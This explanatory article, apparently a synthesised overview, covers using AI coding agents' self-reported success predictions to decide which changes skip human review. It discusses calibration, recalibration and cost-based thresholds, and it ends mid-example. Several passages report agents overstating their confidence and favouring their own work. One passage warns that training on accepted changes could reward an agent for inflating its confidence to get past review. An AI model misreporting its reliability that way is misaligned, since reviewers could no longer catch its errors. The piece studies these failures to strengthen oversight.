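# Routing work to human review using AI agents' self-reported confidence

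## What it means to route work by an agent's confidence

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. People who delegate work to an agent can ask it how likely the work is to be correct. They can then use its answer, called a success prediction or self-reported confidence, to decide which work a person should review. Work with a prediction below a chosen threshold is sent to a person, which is called escalation, and the rest goes through without review.

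A hypothetical software firm has a coding agent that submits 1,000 changes a week, more than its engineers can read closely. For each change, the agent estimates the probability that the change will succeed, say 85%, and the firm has to decide what to do with that number.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had ordered a doubling of output with AI. By the end of the study, in April 2026, AI wrote about 90% of the proposed code changes. The volume of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the pool of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times. The share of changes that got at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Developers did not revert changes at a higher rate, but reverts miss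 many defects. The paper recommends that companies decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and an agent's prediction of its own success is one possible basis for that decision.

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that mandatory human review of agents' code is a dead end because reviewers rubber-stamp plausible code and the queue grows as fast as the agents write. Monperrus proposes that people step in only when an agent flags uncertainty or a change crosses a set risk threshold. The essay synthesises existing evidence and reports no new experiment. Monperrus also concedes that a language model may silently approve a change where an unsure human would speak up, and calls for confidence estimates that track actual correctness. The case for removing people from routine review therefore depends heavily on how well agents' reported confidence matches their correctness.

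### Decisions the number can drive

If an agent predicts a low chance of success before starting a task, the team can give the task to an engineer and avoid a failed attempt. During the work, a low prediction can prompt the agent to stop and ask a question. Once the work is finished, the team can use the prediction to decide whether anyone checks the result. Over months, the record of predictions and results can help the team decide how much freedom to give the agent, such as whether it may merge its own changes to the payment system.

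Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate the chance of success before, during and after coding tasks. In their opening example, the estimated chance of fixing a login-service error was 72% before any code existed, 78% partway through and 92% once the patch was complete, but the patch failed. They describe using the final estimate to send work with low scores to human reviewers and accept work with high scores automatically, but call this delegation "dangerous" when the estimates are poorly calibrated.

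Agents also make escalation decisions where nobody designed an escalation step. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) point out in *Act or Escalate?* that an agent that calls a tool or commits a change has in effect chosen not to ask a human. If an agent never escalates, it spreads its errors at scale, but if it always escalates, it saves nobody any work.

### Calibration and discrimination

An agent is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it succeeds, so that about 80% of the tasks it gives 80% succeed. If *c* is the stated probability and *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, calibration requires Pr(*Y* = 1 | *c* = *p*) = *p* for every value *p* that the agent states. Discrimination is how well the stated probabilities separate tasks that succeed from tasks that fail, even if the probabilities are all too high or too low. An agent can have either property without the other.

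The table below shows two imaginary agents' predictions for ten of the firm's changes, seven correct and three wrong. Each agent's base rate, the share of all tasks of a given kind that it gets right, is 70%. Overconfidence is the amount by which an agent's average prediction exceeds its base rate.

| Change | Result | Constant agent | Inflated agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 70% | 99% |
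| 2 | correct | 70% | 98% |
| 3 | correct | 70% | 97% |
| 4 | correct | 70% | 96% |
| 5 | correct | 70% | 95% |
| 6 | correct | 70% | 94% |
| 7 | correct | 70% | 93% |
| 8 | wrong | 70% | 85% |
| 9 | wrong | 70% | 83% |
| 10 | wrong | 70% | 80% |
| **Average prediction** | | 70% | 92% |
| **Overconfidence** | | none | 22 points |
| **AUROC** | | 0.5 | 1 |

The constant agent is perfectly calibrated, since 70% of the changes it rates at 70% are correct. But its ratings are useless for routing, because any threshold up to 70% accepts all ten changes, including the three wrong ones, and any higher threshold sends all ten to review. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about any forecaster that always states the base rate.

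The inflated agent is badly calibrated, yet it gives every correct change a higher prediction than every wrong one. With a threshold of 90%, the firm reviews only the three wrong changes. But a manager who takes the predictions literally and decides that 80% is safe enough will accept all ten changes, including the three wrong ones.

AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Seven successes and three failures make 21 pairs. The inflated agent orders all 21 correctly and scores 1. The constant agent ties on all 21 and scores 0.5, the same as guessing. If changes 7 and 8 swapped predictions, the inflated agent would get one pair wrong and score 20/21, or about 0.95.

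Recalibration replaces an agent's stated probabilities with corrected ones learned from past tasks whose results are known. This can fix the inflated agent's overconfidence, but it can't help with the constant agent, because all of its tasks would still get the same probability.

A combined score such as the Brier score can hide this difference. The Brier score averages the squared gap between prediction and result, so lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true belief. On the ten changes, the constant agent scores 0.210 and the inflated agent 0.207. Lin and colleagues describe a standard decomposition that explains why the scores are so close. The score equals a fixed term set by the base rate (here 0.210), plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating successes from failures. The constant agent has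 no penalty and no credit. The inflated agent gets the full credit of 0.210 but also a miscalibration penalty of 0.207. A firm that looked only at the Brier score would have little reason to prefer the inflated agent, even though that agent could save it most of its review work.

Real agents often resemble the inflated one, though they rank their work less perfectly. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three ways of prompting agents for confidence and found that stated confidence consistently exceeded the success rate under all three. It concludes that the numbers are useful for ranking but must be recalibrated before they can be treated as probabilities. An agent can also be both overconfident and poor at ranking. In the coding tests by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% success for finished patches when 35% succeeded, and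 its AUROC was only 0.58.

### Where the idea comes from

The problem is much older than language models. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), Chow studied pattern-recognition systems that may decline to classify an input, an ability known as the reject option. The paper gave an optimum rule for declining and showed how the error rate falls as the rejection rate rises. If the loss from declining is a fixed fraction of the loss from an error, the system should answer only when its confidence is high enough that answering has the lower expected loss. Chow had begun the formal analysis in 1957, according to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019).

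That rule needs somebody to state the costs. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, thought this unrealistic in many applications and gave the example of pricing an autopilot's decision to disengage. In their version of selective prediction, the user names an acceptable error rate instead. The method takes a sample of cases with known answers, ranks them by the classifier's confidence, and searches for a threshold that keeps the error rate on accepted cases below the target with high probability. It aims to accept as many cases as it can within that limit. On ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, the method guaranteed an error rate of 2% with 99.9% probability while answering almost 60% of cases. (An answer counted as right if the correct label was among the classifier's top five.)

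In the firm's case, Geifman and El-Yaniv's "coverage" is the share of changes accepted without review, and their "selective risk" is the accepted-error rate, the share of those accepted changes that are wrong. Their method needs only a sensible ranking and does not treat the confidence values as true probabilities, so an agent like the inflated one is still useful. However, the guarantee assumes that future cases resemble the sample.

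Both approaches leave out the person who receives the rejected case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed learning to defer, in which the decision to hand over a case depends on the human's strengths and weaknesses as well as the model's confidence. In their example, if a model is poor at detecting non-pigmented melanoma but the doctor is even worse, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. They also proved that learning to defer reduces to the older reject option if the human's expected loss is the same on every case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, developed a way to train the classifier and the deferral rule together. In their analysis, when only errors matter, the best rule is to defer a case if the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier.

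The value of escalation to the firm depends on the catch rate as well as the agent's success prediction, so a low prediction alone is not a sufficient reason to escalate. The catch rate is the share of wrong results sent to a reviewer that the reviewer recognises as wrong. If the agent is unsure about code with a subtle concurrency bug that no engineer on duty would spot, sending the code to one of them takes an hour of their time without improving the result.

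### What changes when the forecaster is an agent

The classifiers in this older work gave one answer to one input. An agent may take dozens of steps, and multiplying the confidence in each step does not necessarily give the right confidence for the whole task. Lin and colleagues give an example of a task with two steps that must both succeed, where both outcomes depend on the same fair coin flip. Each step succeeds half the time, so a prediction of 50% for each is perfectly calibrated, and multiplying them gives 25%. But if both steps succeed on heads, the task succeeds 50% of the time, and if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the task never succeeds.

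Long tasks also make early predictions weak. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five open-weight models state their confidence at every step of difficult research questions. At the end of a run, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, none of the signals they tested averaged above 0.60. They attribute much of this gap to agents changing direction. On BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark, 87% of runs contained at least one detectable switch, so confidence stated midway often referred to an approach the agent later dropped. Coding agents may switch less often, but the finding is a reason to test midway predictions before relying on them. According to *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), earlier methods for training calibrated confidence all targeted single answers rather than an agent's eventual success on a long task.

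Another difference is that an agent's success prediction is text the model generates, whereas Geifman and El-Yaniv calculated confidence from the classifier's output layer in the same way for every input. The agent's prediction can shift with the wording of the request and with what the agent has just done. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* attributes the overconfidence it measured to agents' tendency to justify actions they have already committed to. That is an interpretation, but it would explain why an agent can be more confident of success after finishing a patch than when it had seen only the task.

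Finally, training may reward an agent for being believed. Developers commonly tune language models on human preferences, and Lin and colleagues cite evidence from 2022 that such tuning can make stated confidence less reliable and more overconfident. A firm could make this worse by training its agent on which changes went through, because reporting higher confidence would then be an easy way to get a change past review. Chow's reject option did not have this problem, because nothing rewarded the classifier for having its answers accepted.

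### The trade

Routing saves reviewers time but lets through some errors that the agents were confident about. If the firm accepts 600 of its 1,000 weekly changes based on their predictions, and 5% of those are wrong, it saves 600 reviews and 30 wrong changes enter the codebase. Reviewers who catch two thirds of errors would have stopped 20 of those 30, so routing lets through 20 more errors a week than full review would. Two thirds is probably generous for engineers who have to get through all 1,000 changes, and with a lower catch rate, routing would add fewer errors.

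Now suppose the predictions on the accepted changes still average 95%, but only 80% of the changes are correct. The firm still saves 600 reviews, but it accepts 120 wrong changes, 80 of which reviewers would have caught. The two weeks look identical when the firm accepts the changes, because it sees only the predictions. It needs an audit, a check of work it has already accepted, to tell them apart.

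## Getting a success prediction from an agent and correcting it

The firm in the running example needs a success prediction for each of its 1,000 weekly changes. It can get one with a single question, such as "How likely is it that this change is correct, from 0 to 100%?" The answer varies with when the firm asks, which agent it asks and how it words the question.

The firm can ask for a prediction before, during or after the work. Asking beforehand costs the least, while asking afterwards gives the agent the most information, since it can inspect the finished change. The firm can question the agent that does the work or a new session of the same model. It can ask whether the change is correct, or tell the agent to look for bugs before giving its prediction.

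### What agents predict about coding tasks

Kaddour and colleagues compared most of these options on the same 100 tasks, drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems that require changes to about four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks, and fresh copies of each model estimated the chance of success. Copies asked beforehand could read the code but not run or change it. Copies asked midway saw the attempt after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. Copies asked afterwards saw the finished patch, and either judged straight away whether it was correct or searched for bugs before judging.

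On finished patches, the average prediction was 73% for GPT, 77% for Gemini and 61% for Claude. The table compares three ways of asking. (Rounding accounts for a one-point difference in GPT's gap.)

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Base rate** | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| **Overconfidence, in points** | | | |
| Before the work | 35 | 77 | 37 |
| After, "is this correct?" | 39 | 55 | 34 |
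| After, "find the bugs" | 26 | 40 | 20 |
| **AUROC** | | | |
| Before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| After, "is this correct?" | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| After, "find the bugs" | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The predictions were mostly too high. When copies of the agent judged finished patches in the ordinary way, they gave 72% of the failed patches at least a 70% chance of success, so a firm that reviewed only patches below 70% would have accepted those failures unread. Gemini's predictions before it started work averaged 99%, which left almost no room to rank one task below another.

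All three models ranked tasks slightly better before the work than after it, even though they had less information, but the sample is too small to establish this difference. GPT's AUROC was 0.62 before the work (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.75) and 0.58 after (0.46 to 0.70). Claude's intervals were about as wide, at 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after. Of the seven intervals the paper gives, only the one for Claude with bug-finding (0.51 to 0.76) is entirely above 0.5, the score for guessing.

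The paper suggests this happens because a plausible patch reassures the agent reading it. In one task involving a web browser's dark-mode setting, the copy asked beforehand estimated a 45% chance of success and said the main risk was not knowing the exact name of an internal setting. The copy that saw the patch found its logic sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

Predictions made midway were no better at identifying failures. Between the first and last checkpoints, the average prediction fell from 67% to 47% for GPT and from 58% to 17% for Claude, but it fell on both successful and failing attempts. Claude's predictions fell slightly more on successful attempts (46 points) than on failing ones (38 points). If the firm had stopped every attempt whose prediction fell, it would have stopped some that were going to succeed. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from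 0.49 to 0.64 as the work went on.

### What looking for bugs changes

Asking for bugs cut overconfidence by 13 to 15 points in all three models. It also raised the average cost of a prediction from $0.23 to $0.52, because the reviewing copy took nearly twice as many steps. The firm would pay $520 a week instead of $230, which is small next to the cost of engineers' time.

The firm benefits from the extra spending only if bug-finding lowers predictions more for patches that fail than for patches that pass. GPT's predictions fell by 11 points on patches that passed and 12 points on patches that failed, so bug-finding lowered the numbers without improving the ranking. Gemini's fell by 5 points on passes and 18 on failures, and Claude's by 8 and 16, but neither difference was statistically significant. For one fix that failed, a copy of the agent predicted an 85% chance of success because the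 one-line change looked like the code around it. Another copy, told to find problems, noticed that a later function would still drop the new field and predicted 25%.

The paper also checked whether the three models' predictions were likely to be right when they agreed. Before the work, all three predictions fell on the same side of 50% for 87% of tasks, but they were right in only 13% of those cases, or about 11 tasks. Mostly, the models agreed that a task would succeed and it then failed. With bug-finding, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right in 38% of those. Agreement among several models that a task will succeed is therefore a poor reason to skip a review.

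Combining predictions may help more. Taking the higher of the predictions made before and after the work gave AUROCs of 0.68 for GPT and 0.65 for Claude, the highest for each model, but it also produced the worst overconfidence. Ranking matters more than overconfidence to a firm that plans to correct the numbers anyway, so this combination is worth testing on a larger sample.

### How agents act on their predictions

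Fresh copies of the model made the predictions in those tests. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models about their own work in three experiments.

The first experiment used 1,140 short Python tasks. Before attempting each task, the model was warned that wrongly predicting success would have serious consequences, and it estimated its chance of succeeding. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at ranking tasks they would solve above tasks they would fail. More capable Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones, but this trend didn't appear in the GPT and Llama families.

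In the second experiment, a model received nine contracts in sequence, each for one Python task, and could accept or decline each one. It earned $1 for correct code and lost $1 for incorrect code. The researchers chose the tasks so that each had a 50% chance of being one the model could solve. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, and one that predicted its successes perfectly would average 50 cents per contract offered.

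The models' decisions were roughly rational given their predictions. Each model fairly consistently accepted contracts when its predicted chance of success was above some threshold and declined them when it was below. The choices also matched those of a somewhat risk-averse decision-maker acting on the same estimates. But the estimates were too high. At a predicted 80% chance of success, a contract has an expected gain of 60 cents (0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $1), so accepting makes sense. If the real chance is 50%, the expected gain is zero.

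If the firm tells an agent to escalate whenever it is less than 80% sure, the agent may follow the rule and still let far too much work through without human review.

Experience helped some models. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of its contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and continued to earn roughly nothing. Sonnet's AUROC did not rise, so its improvement came from accepting fewer contracts. Showing an agent its past failures may therefore make it more cautious without making it better at identifying the tasks it will fail. Even after nine contracts, every model predicted an average success rate above 50%.

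In the third experiment, ten models worked through 499 longer software tasks from SWE-bench Verified and gave a new prediction after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence first grew quickly on tasks they would solve, which raised their AUROC, then reached similar levels on tasks they would fail, which brought AUROC below where it started. Most of the OpenAI models got somewhat better at ranking tasks as they worked. For four of the ten models, predictions made after submitting the work had a significantly higher AUROC than those made after the first step. Models with extended reasoning did no better than the others.

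In this study, confidence rose in the Claude models doing the work, whereas in tests by Kaddour and colleagues it fell in Claude copies watching another agent's attempt. This may be because an agent becomes committed to its own approach, while an observer sees only an unfinished job. But the two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't show whether a fresh copy is the better judge.

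A firm that tests predictions made partway through a task on its own work should compare attempts at the same step. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* describes a small model whose prediction was exactly 50% at the start of every household task in a simulated environment. Those starting predictions could not rank the attempts, yet the model's AUROC pooled across all steps was 0.78. Successful and failed attempts differ in length, so any number that drifts downwards with each step can produce a high pooled AUROC.

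### Results for newer models

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) tested models on terminal tasks, in which an agent configures systems or repairs code by typing commands. They compared GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, with two small ones, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B. Each model saw only the task description and stated its chance of success before starting. The researchers measured actual success over repeated attempts, up to 32 per task.

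All three models were still overconfident on the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 by 13 points, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On the harder one, they were overconfident by two or three points more.

GLM-5.2's 13-point gap is smaller than the gaps of 35 points or more that the earlier coding models showed before starting work, partly because its benchmark was easier. It succeeded in 73% of its attempts, so it could not have overestimated by more than 27 points, and its gap was about half of that maximum. The gaps for GPT-5.2-Codex (35 points out of a possible 65) and Claude Opus 4.5 (37 out of 73) were also about half of the maximum. The terminal study did not measure AUROC, so it can't show whether newer models rank their tasks any better.

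One task shows why the firm needs a separate correction for each agent. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

### Correcting the numbers

A common method of recalibration, Platt scaling, fits a smooth curve to the firm's record of past predictions and results, and reads corrected probabilities off it. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, use this version:

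corrected probability = σ(*a* × logit(*p*) + *c*)

Here *p* is the agent's prediction. The logit turns a probability into log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and σ turns log-odds back into a probability, with σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)). The firm chooses the *a* and *c* that make its recorded results most likely. If *a* is below 1, the correction pulls extreme predictions towards the middle, and a negative *c* lowers all predictions.

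Suppose the firm's record gives *a* = 0.8 and *c* = −1. A prediction of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 19 is 2.94. Multiplying by 0.8 and subtracting 1 gives 1.36, which converts to a probability of about 80%. The other values below are calculated the same way.

| Agent's prediction | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
| 99% | 94% |
| 95% | 80% |
| 90% | 68% |
| 80% | 53% |
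| 70% | 42% |
| 50% | 27% |

The corrected column never changes the order. As long as *a* is above zero, the curve always rises, so a change with a higher prediction also gets a higher corrected probability. Every success–failure pair keeps its order, so AUROC stays the same. (If *a* were zero, every change would get the same probability and AUROC would drop to 0.5.)

Correction alone therefore doesn't have to change which work goes to review. If the firm used to accept every change the agent rated at 90% or more, it can set the threshold at a corrected 68% and accept exactly the same changes. But the firm now knows that a change at the threshold has about a one in three chance of being wrong, and it needs that figure to weigh the cost of an error against the cost of a review.

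Researchers commonly measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into ten bands and average the gap between predicted and actual success, weighting each band by its number of predictions. An error of zero is perfect. For GPT's ordinary predictions on finished patches, Kaddour and colleagues found that Platt scaling brought the error down to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the more expensive bug-finding prompt. But their AUROC was still 0.58. Calibrated predictions that rank so poorly must stay close to the base rate of 35%, so they are similar to those of the constant agent described earlier.

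The firm can improve the ranking somewhat by fitting a separate curve to each kind of work, because this adds information about the type of task. If the agent says 90% for both documentation and database changes, but is right 95% of the time on documentation and 60% on databases, separate curves will rank the database changes as less likely to succeed, whereas a single curve would rank them equally.

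Each curve needs enough data, though. If 160 of 200 past changes with similar predictions were correct, the 80% estimate has a margin of error of about 5.5 points. Splitting the record into four kinds of work would roughly double that margin for each. The firm also needs results for changes with high predictions, which go unreviewed unless the firm audits them. The curve may become inaccurate when the model or the work changes.

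### Signals that can improve the ranking

To rank changes better, the firm needs evidence beyond the agent's stated confidence. One option is to run the agent several times on the same task and treat disagreement between attempts as a warning sign. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) proposes this as a signal that needs no training or access to the model's internals. It is expensive, because five attempts at every change would mean 5,000 runs a week.

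Agreement can also mean that an agent keeps making the same mistake. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) tested a small model on 50 airline tasks, of which it never solved 31. Its actions were about as consistent on the tasks it never solved as on those it sometimes solved (0.50 against 0.46 on the paper's scale), and ranking tasks by consistency was worse than guessing (AUROC below 0.5). *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) likewise treats agreement as an unreliable confidence signal for agents. It cites earlier work in which variation between runs helped decide which results to trust. In that work, choosing the most common answer added at most two points of accuracy because agents had already committed to their early errors.

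A version that uses less compute keeps the agent's research or tool use fixed and repeats only the final answer. *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift* (2026) found that stable final answers were still more likely to be correct after reinforcement learning had changed how the agents worked. The method suits short answers better than code, where two correct patches can look quite different, and it can't reveal errors the agent made before the repeated step.

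Asking an agent to predict the results of reruns is no substitute for running them. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent analyse datasets many times under small variations that should not have affected the conclusion. A supervising agent then read individual analyses and estimated how often a rerun would give a more positive answer. Its estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.34 with the actual frequencies, where 1 would mean identical rankings. When the researchers shuffled the data so that there was nothing to find, the correlation fell to 0.18.

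#### A second model as reviewer

A different model may catch errors that copies of the agent miss, but it has to be capable. Suvarna and colleagues gave three models the same 32 attempts at each terminal task and asked each to pick the one most likely to have succeeded. For attempts by Qwen3.5-9B on the easier benchmark, picking at random would have succeeded 42% of the time, and a perfect judge would have reached 85%. Qwen3.5-9B reached 54% when judging its own attempts, Tmax-9B reached 55%, and GLM-5.2 reached 65%. GLM-5.2 closed more of the gap between random picking and a perfect judge than the small models did, whichever model had produced the attempts.

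The reviewers in this test compared several attempts at one task, whereas the firm has to compare single attempts at many tasks. The result supports using a strong reviewer, but it does not show what AUROC the firm would get.

Models may also favour their own work. In a small test by Kaddour and colleagues with 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Both models were overconfident about both sets, so the scores would have needed correcting whichever model reviewed the patches.

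*Proxy Confidence* (2026) describes a system in which a second model reads the context, the tool description and the agent's proposed action. The system calculates confidence from the probabilities the second model assigns to pieces of text, so that model doesn't have to give a verdict in words. The system works with commercial agents whose internals the customer can't see. However, it judges individual actions, and a task can fail even if each action looked reasonable.

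#### Readings of internal activity

A firm that runs an open-weight model itself can also use the model's internal activity to predict success. Mammen and colleagues tested this with three coding models on command-line, database and Python tasks of up to ten turns. One of their predictors, the action probe, takes the numerical state of the model's last layer at the end of each action and averages these states over the attempt. A simple statistical model, trained on past attempts with known results, then turns the average into a chance of success.

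For the largest model on database tasks, the average probability the model assigned to its own words gave an AUROC of 0.62, a more detailed summary of those probabilities gave 0.74, and the action probe gave 0.84. The probe had the highest AUROC in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, with scores from 0.65 to 0.84. It reads internal states that the model already computes, so it adds almost no computation.

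These rankings are better than those from the coding agents' stated predictions on SWE-bench Pro, but the probe was tested on much shorter tasks and on models with at most 14 billion parameters. The study also did not compare the probe with stated confidence, so a firm would have to run both on its own work to find out how much the probe adds.

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) found that its confidence probe missed failures caused by gaps in the model's capability more often than it missed near misses. Consistency across repeated attempts was similarly unreliable on the airline tasks, where the agent behaved consistently on work it could never do. Both signals can therefore fail on the tasks where the firm most needs a person to take over.

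### Training agents to give better predictions

Developers can also change the agent itself. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model for a correct answer and gives it nothing for a wrong one, whatever confidence it states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty based on the Brier score:

reward = *Y* − (*q* − *Y*)²

Here *Y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated probability. A correct answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer loses 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.04 at 20%.

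If an answer's true chance of being right is *p*, the expected reward is highest when the model states a confidence of *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. In theory, then, the reward favors both calibration and accuracy.

On questions that required combining several passages of text, the model trained with this reward had an expected calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Its accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0%. Its AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.50, an improvement that Platt scaling could not have produced. Prompting the ordinary model to think about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only to 0.34. On other kinds of questions, the model trained with this reward had a calibration error of 0.21, which was less than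 half the ordinary model's 0.46 but still large.

Those models answered questions without using tools. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied agents and first found that the type of tool affects how confident they are. They looked at questions that a small model got wrong with or without tools. On factual questions, its average confidence in its wrong answers was 88% without tools and 95% after training to search. On competition mathematics, it was 97% without tools and 87% after training to run code. They suggest this is because code often produces an error message when something is wrong, whereas a search nearly always returns something. The result is mildly encouraging for the firm's coding agent, though 87% is very high for answers that were all wrong.

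When they trained search agents with the reward from Damani and colleagues, one small agent's calibration error on factual questions fell from 0.53 to 0.09, but its accuracy also fell, from 43% to 22%. The agent could avoid any penalty by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. The *p*² formula suggests why an agent might learn to do this on hard questions, where a serious attempt adds little reward. With a 20% chance of success, an attempt earns 0.04 on average, compared with 0.20 under the ordinary reward.

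Xuan and colleagues therefore separated the rewards for correct and wrong answers:

- correct answer: 1 + *β*₁ × (1 − (1 − *q*)²)
- wrong answer: −*β*₂ × *q*²

The positive numbers *β*₁ and *β*₂ set how much confidence affects the reward. A correct answer now earns at least 1, and a wrong one earns at most 0. With this reward, the same agent reached 45.5% accuracy, while its calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.30 and its AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.70. It lost much of the calibration gain from the previous reward but kept its ability to do the work.

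The value of *q* that maximizes the agent's expected reward matches its true belief only if the settings *β*₁ and *β*₂ are equal. If *β*₁ were twice *β*₂, an agent with a 50% chance of being right would do best to state 67%, so a reward meant to improve calibration would train it to overstate its confidence.

The agents in these experiments had 3 to 7 billion parameters and gave short answers that a program could check. A firm that rents a commercial model usually can't retrain it in this way, but it can choose how to ask for a prediction, add a reviewer, and use its own record to fit a correction. It can test each of these on past changes before it lets any work skip human review.

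## Setting the threshold for escalation

Once the firm has a corrected success prediction for each change, it has to choose the threshold below which a change goes to human review. If the firm can estimate how much an error and a review each cost, it can calculate the threshold from those two costs. If it can't, it can use past results to find a threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted changes under a cap. If the firm is short of reviewers, it may have to escalate fewer changes than it would under either method.

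### Thresholds based on costs

Let *p* be the probability that a change is correct. If the firm accepts the change without review, it pays nothing when the change is correct and the full cost of an error when it is wrong. The expected cost of going ahead is therefore (1 − *p*) × error cost. If the firm escalates, it pays for the review either way. Escalating is cheaper when

review cost < (1 − *p*) × error cost

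Dividing both sides by the error cost and rearranging gives the rule:

escalate if *p* < 1 − review cost / error cost

Suppose a review costs $50 and a wrong change costs $1,000 to find and repair. The threshold is then 1 − 50/1,000, or 0.95. At 95% confidence, going ahead without review has an expected cost of 0.05 × $1,000 = $50, the same as the review. If a wrong change costs only $100, perhaps because it affects an internal report that few people read, the threshold falls to 0.50.

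| Cost of an error | Threshold with a $50 review |
|---|---|
| $50 | 0 (never escalate) |
| $100 | 0.50 |
| $200 | 0.75 |
| $500 | 0.90 |
| $1,000 | 0.95 |
| $5,000 | 0.99 |

Using one threshold for all changes would waste money because some errors cost more than others. For example, a firm might pay $50 for each review and have a change that is 80% likely to be correct. If an error would cost $100, skipping review costs $20 on average, so a threshold of 0.95 would make the firm spend $50 to avoid a $20 loss. If an error would cost $1,000, skipping review costs $200 on average, and with a threshold of 0.50 the firm would accept that loss to save $50.

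*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) gives a similar example from software that reads invoices and bank statements. Misreading a letter in a paragraph matters much less than turning 1,250.00 into 12,500.00. Lonkar recommends fixing acceptance limits before looking at test results. For the firm, this would mean agreeing on error costs first, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards to get a convenient number of reviews.

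The rule assumes that reviewers recognise every wrong change. If they miss some, a review is worth less and the threshold should be lower.

### What overconfidence costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju proved that this threshold is the only one that minimises expected cost if the probabilities are calibrated. They also proved that a constant bias in the probabilities raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more.

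If the firm sets the threshold at 95% and an agent overstates its chances by 10 points, a change with an 85% chance of being correct passes without human review, so the effective threshold is 85%.

If an agent states a 97% probability that a change is correct when the true probability is 87%, the firm accepts the change at an expected cost of 0.13 × $1,000 = $130, when a review would have cost $50. Believing the agent therefore costs the firm $80 on average. The loss equals the gap between the proper threshold and the true probability, multiplied by the error cost. It is largest, at $100, for a change with a true probability of 85%, and shrinks to zero at 95%.

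At this threshold, overstated confidence can cost the firm far more than understated confidence, which costs at most the $50 spent on an unnecessary review. Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT-5.2-Codex was overconfident by 39 points on finished patches. If it overstated its confidence by that much on every patch, its effective threshold would be 0.56, and the firm could lose up to $390 on a single change.

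The firm should therefore apply the rule to corrected probabilities. With the example correction curve from the previous section, a change needs a stated probability of about 99.3% to reach a corrected 95%. A change with a stated probability of 99% has a corrected probability of 94% and still goes to review. For changes with a $100 error cost, a stated probability of 78% is enough to skip review.

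### Thresholds based on past results

The cost rule is hard to use when nobody can estimate the cost of an error. For example, a wrong change might cause no trouble for a year and then expose customer data. The firm can instead cap the error rate among the work it accepts without human review, as Geifman and El-Yaniv proposed.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, use a step-by-step version of this approach. They start with a very strict threshold and lower it gradually. At each step, they count the past cases that the threshold would have accepted and how many of those were wrong, then use the exact binomial distribution to calculate an upper limit on the true error rate. With a required certainty of 90%, this limit is the highest error rate that would still produce so few errors at least 10% of the time. They stop when the limit exceeds the cap and use the last threshold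 that passed.

Suppose the firm has 500 past changes with known results, 50 of which were wrong, and wants to be 90% certain that at most 5% of accepted changes are wrong.

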